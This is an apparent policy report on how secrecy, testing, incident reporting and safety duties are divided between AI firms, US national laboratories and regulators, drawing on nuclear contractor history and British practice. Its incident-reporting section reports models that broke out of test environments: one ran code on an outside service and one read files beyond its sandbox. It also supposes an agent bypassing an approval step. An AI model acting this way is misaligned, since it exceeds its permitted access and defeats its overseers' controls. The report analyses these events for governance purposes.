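The statute bans disclosing a firm's secrets but does not specify to whom, and the government has read the ban broadly. In a patent lawsuit summarised by Midpage, a legal research service, the company Hitkansut sought details of a process used in CRADA research, including its temperatures and times. The government argued that the statute protected its partners' information even from the opposing party in a lawsuit. A laboratory that learned of a flaw from a firm's confidential documents might therefore hesitate to warn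 another laboratory. The easiest solution is for the laboratory and the firm to agree in the CRADA that either may share safety findings with other government users.

The Bridge Agreement for Genesis projects is based on the same statute, so its results can get the same protection. The statute does not cover ordinary purchases, so their secrecy depends on the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request a federal agency's records but has several exemptions. A *Statutory Appendix* filed with the Supreme Court reprints the two that matter most here. One covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and the other anything that a different statute requires or allows the agency to withhold.

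The commercial exemption is fairly easy to use. The Supreme Court ruled in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) that an agency does not have to show that release would cause substantial competitive harm. The information qualifies if its owner normally keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A firm that treats its test results this way can probably keep the government's copy secret.

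The public-records exemption for information protected by other statutes applies to a statute passed after October 2009 only if that statute specifically cites the exemption. The 2021 law's 30-year extension of protection for CRADA results does not cite it, so someone requesting a seven-year-old result could argue that its protection ended after five years. The government would presumably reply that the extension only lengthens an older protection, which does mention the public-records law.

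A Freedom of Information Act request may not obtain a laboratory's licence with an AI firm, because the Act covers only agency records and the standard operating contract treats most of the laboratory contractor's purchasing files as the contractor's own property. The Pentagon signed its AI contracts itself, which is partly why a lawsuit could lead to their disclosure.

### What system cards say about government tests

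The public mostly hears about government tests from the firms' system cards, which are no longer entirely voluntary. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how far outside evaluators were involved. Firms may redact details to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, but they must say what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

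To judge a test, a reader needs to know the task, the threshold that would have caused concern, the score, the model version, and what the firm did as a result. The table compares how much of this information two cards from 2026 provide.

| Test | Task | Threshold | Score | Version | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA's nuclear tests, in the card for Claude Opus 4.6 | Nuclear and radiological risks; no details | Not given | Not given | Not given | The results "inform" safety measures |
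| CAISI's biology test, in the same card | Suggesting protocols and ideas to biology experts, over one week | Not given | Not given | Opus 4.6; the card does not specify which safeguards were on | Not given |
| Anthropic's own virology tests, in the same card | Planning the steps to acquire and make two viruses | 0.80 | 0.79 and 0.90 | Best result from several versions, some without safeguards | Evidence for keeping the existing safeguards |
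| The British institute's cyber tests, in the card for GPT-5.6 | Expert hacking challenges and simulated attacks on networks | Not given | 95 per cent on the challenges; completed one network attack in 7 of 10 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol, before release | No separate consequence given |

The missing CAISI result matters because Anthropic found it difficult to judge whether Opus 4.6 could substantially help a state weapons programme, a capability that would have called for stronger safeguards. Its automated tests had become too easy to rule this out, so it relied mainly on trials with people and on expert red-teaming. It decided that the model fell short of that threshold but warned that the margin was narrowing. CAISI had spent a week on a closely related question, and readers cannot tell whether its testers agreed.

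OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows that a firm can report a government test more fully. It gives the British institute's margins of error and the scores of the previous model, GPT-5.5, which completed the same network attack in 2 of 10 attempts. It also reports the institute's warning that the simulated networks were smaller and simpler than real ones. None of these details would help anyone attack a network. The card does not give a score at which the institute would have advised OpenAI to delay the release, but the institute may not have set one.

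Nuclear risk has become less visible in Anthropic's model cards since February. The Opus 4.6 card set joint danger thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By September, the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 defined the equivalent thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

There are good reasons to keep some results private. A list of questions that a model answered dangerously would show people how to misuse it, and a firm could train its next model on published questions, which would spoil the test. OpenAI withheld parts of its internal report on GPT-5.6's safeguards because attackers might find them useful. The reasons are even stronger for nuclear weapons, because even marking an answer right or wrong can reveal a secret.

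Outsiders cannot catch mistakes in NNSA's nuclear results because too little about them is public. Anthropic, by contrast, published its chemical and biological results for Mythos 5.1 in some detail, so a group called MCNAIR could review the company's conclusion that the model could not replace rare weapons experts. The group urged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties, run more studies with people, and commission independent risk assessments. Anthropic may disagree, but it has a specific criticism to answer.

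Government agencies also sometimes withhold more than security requires. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026), in July 2026 NNSA released the unclassified summary of a study on how plutonium ages in warheads, with every word of its content blacked out. Congress had ordered the study. The summary's full text came out in August. The group's *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) argues that the summary casts doubt on NNSA's case for urgently making new warhead cores. The group has long criticised that programme, so its reading of the science may be one-sided. But the summary was unclassified from the start, and NNSA had an interest in the debate over new cores.

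NNSA has a similar interest in its AI partnerships because it both tests models and wants to use them. If the tests were secret, it would be hard to tell whether NNSA's desire to use a model had affected its judgment of the risk.

Outsiders with permission to see the secrets could provide some of the missing scrutiny. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic promised to show the redacted passages to some external reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate. NNSA could do the same with cleared scientists outside the partnership. It could also publish which model it tested and when, whether the two sides had agreed on a threshold beforehand, and whether the firm changed anything afterwards, since none of these facts describes a weapon. A failing result is more sensitive, even without details, because a hostile government would learn from it which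 model to steal, but NNSA could wait to publish it until the firm had added safeguards or retired the model.

### Reporting incidents

Laboratories have reported accidents to the government for decades. Before the directives changed in August 2026, the main rule was the Energy Department's occurrence reporting order, O 232.2A, which binds a contractor once the order is included in its operating contract. It covers events such as fires, injuries, spills and safety equipment failures, and some near misses. Separate department rules cover security breaches and cyberattacks.

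The order sorts events mostly by what happened, so a fire in a fume hood is reportable whether a technician or an AI agent started it. The order has no category for AI, so an incident in which an agent got around an approval step without damaging anything might not fit. The contractor could report it as a near miss or a management concern, but that would be a matter of judgment.

The firms' duties come from other governments and concern much rarer events. California's act requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model or the theft of its weights. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls,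 if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, but the state is due to publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours but is not due to take effect until 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The EU's code of practice, which firms may sign to show they comply with the act, allows between 2 and 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm. Anthropic's September card lists the California act and the European code among the regimes Anthropic has to satisfy.

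The table applies these rules to four possible incidents at a laboratory. It leaves out any duties that the parties have added by contract.

| Incident | Operating contractor's duty | Firm's duty |
|---|---|---|
| An agent starts a fire that burns a technician | Report the fire and the injury to the department | Possibly report to California, if the firm finds out and the cause was a loss of control |
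| An agent gets around an approval step but causes no damage | Unclear; perhaps report a near miss | Probably none |
| A model writes possible Restricted Data on an unclassified computer | Report a security incident to the department | Probably none, and the firm may not be allowed to learn the details |
| Someone steals a firm's model weights from a laboratory computer | Report a cyberattack to the department | Report to the EU within five days under the code; report to California only if someone dies or is injured |

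In each case the contractor is likely to know first. The firm's legal deadlines generally start when it discovers the incident, so they are of little use if the contractor doesn't tell the firm. On an isolated network, the firm has no logs of its own to check.

The second incident is the most likely to go unreported, and it may be the most useful warning. California's rule on deception covers a model that deceives its developer, but this agent would have evaded the laboratory's controls. The act also excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. That might exempt some of the laboratories' work, but it is unclear whether the exclusion covers a private contractor.

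Similar events have already happened at organisations that test models. During the British institute's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was given an impossible task and ran code on an outside service, which set off a security alert at the institute. Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in an outside tester's closed environment and read files beyond it. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed these events in their cards, although neither event seems to have caused the kind of harm that California's law covers. Anthropic rated its incident low severity.

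A laboratory using either model would have wanted to know about these events before the card came out, especially if its own agents worked in a similar closed environment. It could ask for a licence term requiring the firm to report, within a few days, any case in which the model escaped its limits at any customer or tester. In return, the contractor would report such cases at the laboratory to the firm, with classified details removed. They could agree to this without a new law, but the contractor would need the department's permission to share anything sensitive.

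## How were safety terms divided between the government and its nuclear contractors?

The laboratories' current operating contracts descend from agreements the Army negotiated in a hurry during the Second World War. Under those agreements, contractors did work whose dangers nobody could yet measure, and the government bore almost all of the financial risk. Congress and the Energy Department added most of the enforceable safety terms decades later, after accidents and scandals.

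### Two wartime contracts

The University of California agreed to run Los Alamos without being told what the laboratory was for. Seidel (1992), in *The University of California and the Mobilization of Science for National Defense*, recounts that Robert Underhill, secretary of the university's governing board, negotiated the contract in February 1943. The Army told him only that the project would never have more than 250 people or cost more than $7.5 million a year. The board worried about liability, partly because the site was outside California, and asked Underhill to look into it, but he accepted the contract anyway.

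The final version took effect that April and gave the university two jobs, business management and technical procurement. For security reasons, the university had no representative at Los Alamos with as much authority as the military commander or J. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director, so it could not have supervised the laboratory's safety.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, planned to put the scientists in uniform once the dangerous work began. At least one senior physicist, Robert Bacher, submitted a resignation that would take effect if this happened. The scientists remained civilians, and radiation safety therefore stayed with them. A health group under a young doctor, Louis Hempelmann, advised Oppenheimer, and the leaders of each experiment decided how to handle their own material. Two physicists, Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, died after accidents with the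 same plutonium core in August 1945 and May 1946. Slotin was holding two parts of the assembly apart with a screwdriver. The laboratory stopped doing such experiments by hand only after his death.

Du Pont, the chemical company that built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State, knew much more about its task and was less willing to do it. Its managers feared an accident that might devastate the surrounding area, according to the Nuclear Museum. They also could not test the process on a small scale, because even a laboratory version of the reactor needed about 45 tons of uranium and uranium oxide. The *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, which the company and the government wrote nine months after work began, recorded Du Pont's duties and its reluctance.

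Groves persuaded Du Pont by appealing to patriotism. The company asked for a fee of one dollar, and the government agreed to pay all its costs and indemnify it against claims and losses from the work. Du Pont accepted the same fee and terms in 1950 for the plant that would make material for the hydrogen bomb. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that the company had only just received its first dollar, because closing the Hanford contract had taken so long.

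At Hanford, Du Pont made most of the reactor safety decisions, with advice from physicists at the University of Chicago and approval from the Army. The Chicago project also set the limit on workers' exposure to radiation, and Du Pont's medical staff enforced it. The physicists had designed the first reactor with 1,500 tubes for uranium fuel. Du Pont's engineers, who were used to chemical plants behaving worse than expected, insisted on room for 2,004 as a margin, and some of the physicists complained that this wasted time and money. When the reactor started in September 1944, it shut down within about a day because xenon-135, a fission product, was absorbing the neutrons. The extra tubes let the operators add enough fuel to overcome the problem.

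That dispute was more about whether the reactor would work than whether it would hurt anyone, but it shows that Du Pont was cautious even with almost no money at stake. Its reputation and its employees' lives were at stake. It also had engineers good enough to challenge the government's scientists, which the University of California, as an institution, did not have at Los Alamos.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

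Both contractors wanted to leave after the war. Du Pont handed Hanford to General Electric in 1946. The University of California repeatedly announced that it would give up Los Alamos, but the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that replaced the Army in 1947, kept asking it to stay.

Underhill complained mainly about control and demanded that the government stop directing the university's technical staff. He had some reason to, since Groves had chosen the laboratory's new director without consulting the university. The AEC promised as much local responsibility as the national programme allowed. In Seidel's account, the matter was settled because Ernest Lawrence, the university's most powerful physicist, wanted the AEC to pay for a particle accelerator at Berkeley and argued for cooperation. In January 1948 the university agreed to act as the AEC's agent at Los Alamos with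 only nominal responsibility, a role Underhill had described as "simply lending a name and holding things together".

The arrangement lasted for decades, and the two sides amended it instead of replacing it. The wartime contract had reached modification number 114 by the time of a 1971 incident with a radioactive capsule at Los Alamos, described in *Bramer v. United States* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1976).

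The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) sponsored the work, owned the plants and the nuclear material, and decided whether the operations were safe. Expert committees advised it on reactors but could not overrule it. When Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, the AEC began licensing their reactors while also promoting the industry. Congress eventually separated these two jobs, and in 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the licensing of commercial reactors. The weapons plants and most of the laboratories' nuclear facilities went to the agency that became the Energy Department, which continued to regulate itself.

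### What indemnity does to caution

Private companies would not build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would not sell them enough cover. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. A reactor's owner had to buy the insurance that was available, at first $60 million, and the government promised up to $500 million more. The act capped liability to the public at that total. It also let the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) indemnify its own contractors. The government has always had two good arguments for indemnifying contractors: victims can collect without first proving which company was at fault, and capable contractors will take the work.

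The indemnity for contractors is broad enough to cover even gross negligence, and ordinary contract terms add further protection. Under an older operating contract for Berkeley Lab, the University of California could be reimbursed for legal costs, court judgments and most other losses. In return, it had to send the government copies of the court papers and get approval from Berkeley Lab's contracting officer for any settlement. These conditions gave the government some control over the lawsuits, but not over the conduct that led to them.

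To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a precaution would cut the chance of a serious accident at a plant this year from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, and the accident would cause $500 million of damage. The precaution is worth 1 per cent of $500 million, or $5 million. The government reimburses the plant's costs, so the contractor does not pay for the equipment it requires. However, the precaution slows production, which reduces the contractor's annual bonus by $200,000.

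If the contractor bears a share *s* of the damage, it gains financially from the precaution when

0.01 × *s* × $500 million > $200,000, so *s* > 0.04

A contractor that had to pay just 4 per cent of the damage would have a financial reason to take the precaution. With full indemnity, it pays none of the damage (*s* = 0) and saves $200,000 by skipping a precaution worth $5 million to everyone else. Its managers may still act responsibly despite this incentive, as Du Pont's did.

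Penalties can restore the incentive to take a precaution without making the contractor pay for accidents. If inspectors catch a missing precaution one time in four, a penalty above $800,000 is enough, because a quarter of $800,000 equals the lost bonus. That is far less than the $20 million, or 4 per cent of an accident's cost, that the contractor would otherwise have to bear for the same incentive, and the contractor pays the penalty before anyone gets hurt. But somebody has to write a rule requiring the precaution and send inspectors who can tell whether it is in place.

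### Rocky Flats

The Rocky Flats plant near Denver made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. Dow Chemical ran it first, and Rockwell International took over in 1975. The government paid Rockwell's costs, indemnified it, and gave it performance bonuses that depended heavily on production.

On 6 June 1989, agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant, which belonged to the Department of Energy. The FBI's affidavit cited a 1986 department memorandum acknowledging that some of the plant's waste handling was illegal. Rockwell complained that it could not obey both the environmental laws and its contract, because the department had given it no lawful place to send some of its waste. The department replaced Rockwell within months.

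In March 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes, mostly illegal handling of hazardous waste and pollution of local water, and paid an $18.5 million fine. The fine was a record for a hazardous-waste case, but less than Rockwell had received in bonuses for running the plant. Prosecutors charged no individuals at Rockwell or the department, although members of the grand jury had wanted them to.

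Neighbours of the plant sued Rockwell and Dow in 1990 over plutonium contamination. The companies settled in 2016 for $375 million, which the government covered under its indemnity. The main cost Rockwell could not pass on was therefore its criminal fine.

Rockwell was convicted under environmental laws that apply to any factory. The department's own safety orders played little part, because it had no power to fine a contractor for breaking them. The department could cut Rockwell's bonus or end its contract, but it also wanted the plutonium cores, and a harsh penalty might have slowed their delivery.

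### The reforms of 1988 and after

Congress began to change the system in 1988, a year before the raid, by passing two reforms. Confidence in the department's ageing plants had fallen, particularly after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986.

The Price-Anderson Amendments Act kept the indemnity but let the department fine contractors up to $100,000 a day for each violation of a nuclear safety requirement. At that rate, the contractor in the example above would pass $800,000 in fines on the ninth day. Congress exempted seven institutions from these fines by name, including the University of California and AT&T, which had run Sandia since 1949 without a fee. The reasoning was that organisations making little or no profit from the work might leave if fined. The department could therefore cite all three nuclear weapons laboratories for violations but not fine them. In 2005, Congress removed the exemption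 for new contracts and capped a non-profit contractor's fines at its fee for the year.

The department also needed rules that it could enforce with fines. It issued the first, on procedure and radiation protection, in 1993. It then added quality assurance and, in 2001, a requirement for contractors to analyse the hazards of each nuclear facility and get approval for the controls. In 2006 it added a rule on ordinary worker safety, which covered hazards such as falls, chemicals and electricity. Together with the safety cycle now in the contracts, these rules filled much of the gap that indemnity had left.

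The biggest penalty usually comes through the contract. In 2014 a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground repository because workers had packed it with an organic absorbent that reacted with the nitrate salts inside. NNSA cut the operating contractor's fee for that year by about 90 per cent, or $57 million, far more than fines would have come to. The contractor had a large fee to lose because Los Alamos had moved from the university to a profit-making consortium in 2006.

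### A board that can only recommend

The other 1988 reform created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency with up to five members who are experts in nuclear safety. It reviews the weapons laboratories' nuclear facilities, the weapons plants and some waste sites. Its legal mission is to advise the Energy Secretary "in the role of the Secretary as operator and regulator" (quoted in Sosson, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, 2026). Congress therefore left the Secretary responsible for both operating and regulating the facilities.

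According to ExchangeMonitor, a trade publication, the board has no regulatory authority and the department does not have to follow its recommendations. But the Secretary must answer each one publicly. If he accepts it, the department must write a plan to carry it out, and if he finally rejects it, he must explain the decision to Congress. The board also has the right to inspect facilities and obtain documents, and it keeps inspectors at five sites.

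This gave the board considerable influence for about thirty years, since few Secretaries wanted to explain in public why they had ignored a panel of nuclear experts. But they could still refuse its advice, and the department rejected the board's 2019 recommendation on the tritium facilities at Savannah River, where a fire after an earthquake could expose nearby workers to large doses of radiation. The board then asked for an annual report on the department's own improvements there.

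The board has lost nearly all its members, and its influence depends on having them. According to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025), its chair retired in January 2025, leaving two members, one short of a quorum. Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reported that one of the two finished his term that October. The remaining member, Patricia Lee, has a term ending in October 2027. The Government Accountability Office's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) notes that a 2020 law restricted members from staying past their terms, so the board could not keep its old members until new ones arrived.

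The Spokesman-Review reported that after a year without a quorum, the board would lose its power to issue formal recommendations. It could still give advice, but the Secretary would not have to respond to it. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) reported that the board's staff were still examining the plutonium facility at Los Alamos.

The board has also lost access to information. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress in July that its problems with access were the most serious in its history. The department had explicitly refused eight requests in six months and left many others unanswered. Some refusals ended access the board's staff had held for years, such as to a regular call where NNSA's sites discuss safety problems. NNSA also stopped supporting a review of the electrical testers used on nuclear explosives at the Pantex plant in Texas,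 saying it needed to check whether the board had jurisdiction over the subject.

NNSA gave reasons for most of the refusals. It said that some documents recorded unfinished internal discussions, and that some meetings mostly concerned buildings outside the board's remit. These are ordinary reasons to exclude an outsider, and the board probably does not need to attend every planning meeting. But NNSA had also permanently exempted two Pantex projects from parts of the nuclear safety rules, and when the board asked for the technical reviews behind the exemptions, NNSA replied that the reviews were "intended strictly for internal purposes". That reason is less convincing, because an outside reviewer can hardly judge an exemption without seeing why the agency granted it.

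On 29 April, Lee (2026) wrote to ask the Secretary either to fulfil the outstanding requests or to refuse them formally. He had not replied by July. The day after her letter, Sosson, a department official, still described the relationship as productive, with the department supplying more than 3,000 documents a year. The two accounts can both be true, because those documents may not include the ones the board needs. In late November, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported on the board's exclusion from reports, schedules and databases at the Nevada nuclear site.

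A similar dispute arose in 2018. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that the board's staff had trouble getting documents after the department changed its policy, though officials denied changing their approach to safety. Congress then told the two agencies to sign a memorandum of understanding about access, which they did in 2022. The board says that many of the refusals in 2026 violated the memorandum. The board has no obvious way to enforce the memorandum or the statute behind it, which provides for "prompt and unfettered access", other than complaining to Congress.

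### The rewriting of the safety rules

The department has been rewriting its safety requirements while the board is weak. It must publish proposed changes to its regulations and invite comments, but it can change its directives internally, so the public can find out less about those changes.

In January 2026, NPR reported that the department had rewritten more than a dozen orders for a new programme of experimental reactors and shared them with the reactor companies but not with the public (Brumfiel, 2026, *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*). The new versions were about a third as long as the originals, with more than 750 pages removed. They no longer required an engineer to take responsibility for each critical safety system, and they dropped the principle of keeping radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" even when they are already within the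 legal limit. The department published the orders about a month after NPR's report.

Shorter rules are not necessarily weaker. Kathryn Huff, who ran the department's nuclear energy office until 2024, told Brumfiel that the radiation principle was worth reconsidering because people had often applied it too strictly. But she said some of the other changes clearly loosened the rules, and she thought the public should have been able to discuss them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also wants to drop the principle, but it has published a draft of its proposal. AIP, a physics organisation, contrasts that with the department's approach.

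The directives that the department revised in August 2026 affect the laboratories more directly. The effort was originally called Project Velocity, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Rebranded DOE initiative meant to review operation at national labs* (2026). More changes may follow, since a deputy director of Los Alamos said in May that about 80 orders were under review, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE reviewing orders under “Project Velocity” to accelerate nuclear enterprise work* (2026).

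Two senior Democrats, Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray, asked the department's inspector general in November to investigate the changes, in a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). They fear that the changes end standardised reporting of accidents and injuries and give contractors too much discretion. They also want to know whether contractors proposed or drafted any of the new wording. DOE had said that it reviewed the directives with "laboratory leaders", nearly all of whom work for the contractors that the directives are supposed to restrain. It makes sense to consult these leaders because they know best which rules waste time, but outsiders cannot tell whether the department only asked for their advice or let them write the rules.

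The regulations have been harder to change. In January the Department of Energy's *Worker Safety and Health Requirements To Support Reform of Nuclear Reactor Testing* (2026) proposed relaxing the worker-safety rule for contractors that build or run certain nuclear facilities. AIHA (2026), an association of workplace-health specialists, reported that the change would remove some requirements for individual approvals. In May the department issued *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule that would have made many other regulations expire automatically unless the Secretary extended them. It withdrew the rule in July, after critics objected during the comment period. According to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a parallel proposal is still open.

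Even the May rule would have kept the main nuclear safety regulations. The department explained that they support the Price-Anderson indemnity, which it needs to attract contractors, and that letting them expire would be inconsistent with the law. The indemnity once weakened the contractors' reason for caution, but it now helps to keep the safety rules in place. An NNSA operating contract published by the Department of Energy (2017) includes the nuclear indemnity two clauses before the one that makes directives binding.

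### When the firms paid: the lithography agreement of 1997

The government paid its nuclear contractors, but in 1997 a group of chip companies paid three national laboratories to work for them. Livermore, Sandia and Berkeley had been developing extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which uses light of a very short wavelength to print very small circuits. When federal funding for the work ran out, Intel, Motorola and AMD formed a company called EUV LLC and signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) worth about $250 million over three years, the largest the department had ever made.

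In return for their money, the companies got exclusive rights to use the laboratories' inventions in chipmaking and the right to buy the new machines first. The most difficult negotiations were about foreign access. No American company was strong enough to make the machines alone, so EUV LLC wanted to bring in foreign toolmakers. The department let the Dutch company ASML take part after it promised to do some of its research and manufacturing in the United States. The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon stayed out.

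The parties had little need to negotiate about safety. The experiments' powerful lasers and hot plasma were ordinary laboratory hazards that the operating contracts already covered, and nobody was asking whether someone could use the finished machine to do harm.

That question came up about twenty years later, when ASML had become the only company able to make the machines. The United States kept them out of China mainly by persuading the Dutch government to withhold an export licence. ASML's promises about jobs and factories could not have done this. Research agreements usually end long before anyone knows how important the resulting technology will be, so the government has to rely on other laws to control where that technology goes. The government used an export law in the same way against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

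The agreement is closer to the AI partnerships than the wartime contracts are, because the firms brought their own money and wanted a commercial product. But in 1997 the laboratories had the knowledge the firms needed, and the government could attach conditions to it. The firms now have the knowledge about general AI models, and the laboratories' bargaining position is strongest in the subjects they know best, such as nuclear weapons and the behaviour of materials.

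### How far the comparison with AI holds

| | Nuclear contractor | AI firm working with a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the hazardous technology | The government | The firm |
| Who the customers are | The government | Companies, governments and the public, in many countries |
| Who knows most about it | The contractor's staff and the government, with access to the same secrets | The firm, except on classified subjects |
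| Who pays for the work | The government | The firm, the government or both |
| Who pays if a third party is harmed | Mostly the government, for a nuclear accident | Often the firm, unless its contract or a nuclear indemnity shifts the cost |
| What happens if the two sides part | The government keeps the plant and hires another contractor | The firm keeps its technology, and may withdraw it |

The most important difference is that the government owned its nuclear facilities, whereas AI firms own their models. When the government replaced Rockwell at Rocky Flats, the new contractor took over the same buildings and most of the same staff. In a dispute with an AI firm, the government could switch to another firm's model, but it could not hire a new contractor to run the old one. The AEC could also inspect its reactors at any time because it owned them, while federal testers see a firm's unreleased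 model when the firm agrees.

A second difference is where the harm would happen. Plutonium from Rocky Flats contaminated land around Denver, and the department could reduce that danger by controlling one plant. A model that a laboratory uses safely may also be available to millions of other people. Strict rules at Los Alamos would protect its workers and secrets, but they would not stop someone in another country from asking the public version for help with a pathogen.

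These differences rule out copying the nuclear system for commercial models. But many of its failures had little to do with who owned the plants.

The lesson about indemnity still holds and may apply quite directly to AI firms. The government indemnified Du Pont, but an AI firm in a CRADA normally has to indemnify the government, which gives the firm a reason to be careful. However, the Price-Anderson indemnity protects anyone who may be liable for a nuclear accident at a covered facility, including suppliers. If a firm's model gave bad advice that contributed to a release of plutonium at a laboratory, the government would probably pay for the damage. The fines introduced in 1988 also apply to suppliers, so the department might be able to fine the firm if it had broken a nuclear safety rule, but no current rule clearly sets out what the supplier of a language model must do. A laboratory that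 wants to use a model near nuclear material should therefore write the firm's duties into the contract, because neither liability nor the existing rules will reliably make the firm careful.

Rocky Flats also shows how bonuses can undermine safety. Rockwell's managers could see that the department wanted production and paid for it, regardless of the safety orders. The Genesis Mission's targets for speed and autonomy could have a similar effect on laboratory managers if the department rewards contractors for adopting AI quickly but not for adopting it safely. The department can set these rewards without any AI firm's consent.

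The safety board's experience is relevant to outside testing of AI models. An adviser without the power to decide can still do useful work if it has experts, a right to see the evidence, and a public response from the decision-maker. The board had all three for most of its history but has now lost much of each, even though Congress wrote its access and membership into law. CAISI has less protection than the board had. It has experts, but its access depends on agreements with the firms, and no published term requires a firm or an agency to respond publicly to its findings.

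Some of the most effective tools for enforcing nuclear safety terms will not transfer to partnerships with AI firms. NNSA could take $57 million from the contractor at Los Alamos because it was paying that contractor a fee. When a firm donates its model, NNSA has no fee to cut. Losing one laboratory as a customer would also be a small penalty for a company that sells worldwide.

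## What other ways of dividing these responsibilities exist or have been proposed?

Britain has assigned AI model testing to an institute that runs no national laboratories and doesn't depend on the models for its own programme. Several American proposals would go further by giving testers legal powers or bringing in outside assessors. They differ mainly in who sets the standard, who tests, who can stop a project, and who pays.

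### The British arrangement

The British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025. These are public, unlike the Energy Department's 24 memoranda of that year, and each states that it is voluntary and not legally binding.

The UK government's three 2025 memoranda with frontier AI firms differ in how much access they promise the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's testing body. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is mostly about public services and economic growth, and on safety it continues an existing research partnership with AISI. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) adds that the work "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information. The firmest commitment is in the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and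 Google DeepMind* (2025), in which the firm agrees to give AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models during the agreement's 36 months. None of the three specifies how long before a release AISI gets a model, or what result should delay the release.

Google also promised British scientists priority access to its research tools, such as AlphaGenome, and help setting up automated laboratories. These scientists are separate from the AISI officials who test models. The scientists' access does not depend on AISI's tests, and the officials have no say over what the scientists may use.

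According to Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Google DeepMind has let AISI test its most capable models since the institute opened in November 2023. A second memorandum between the two covers joint research, including ways to monitor a model's written reasoning. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release and with hiring excellent technical staff for less than the private sector pays. They add that AISI cannot legally compel a firm to share a model.

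The institute also lacked full independence from the firms' partners in government, because it belonged to the science and technology department, which signed all three memoranda and wanted the firms to invest in Britain. The Google memorandum has a clause on conflicts of interest, but it covers only future government purchases. The British department's conflict is milder than the Energy Department's, because the British department did not run weapons laboratories that used the firms' models.

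### The dispute over who tests first

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and described this as existing policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

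Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI. This was the second time in a month that the firm had not submitted a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). It is unclear whether the White House had asked Anthropic privately before that release. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that his staff lacked access.

The White House had a reasonable security concern, since a model that is very good at finding software flaws could expose American networks, and every additional organisation that holds it early adds some risk of a leak. But the two governments could have tested the model at the same time, and they already had a framework for cooperating. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, an agreement with Britain, provides for CAISI and AISI to work together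 to understand the most advanced models and to exchange staff.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) notes that neither the president's representatives nor the two firms immediately commented. Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) reports that the reversal followed private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Neither government appears to have published a rule about the order of testing, so the White House could make the same request for the next model.

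The episode strengthened the case for a British law. In November *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in the country's AI safety rules, including the lack of a legal right to access models, of independent checks of firms' safety claims, and of a power to stop a dangerous model. The government has so far proposed something narrower. In October Narayan planned to tighten the duty to report AI-related security breaches for companies that run critical infrastructure, but not for AI developers.

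On 6 December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected mandatory testing. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports his argument that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it legislated alone, because the United States and China dominate frontier development. The institute lost access in September without any such law, which partly undermines his argument. But a British law could not have overridden the American request. It could only have banned the firms from selling an untested model in Britain, and a firm that had to choose between the two governments would probably have delayed its British launch.

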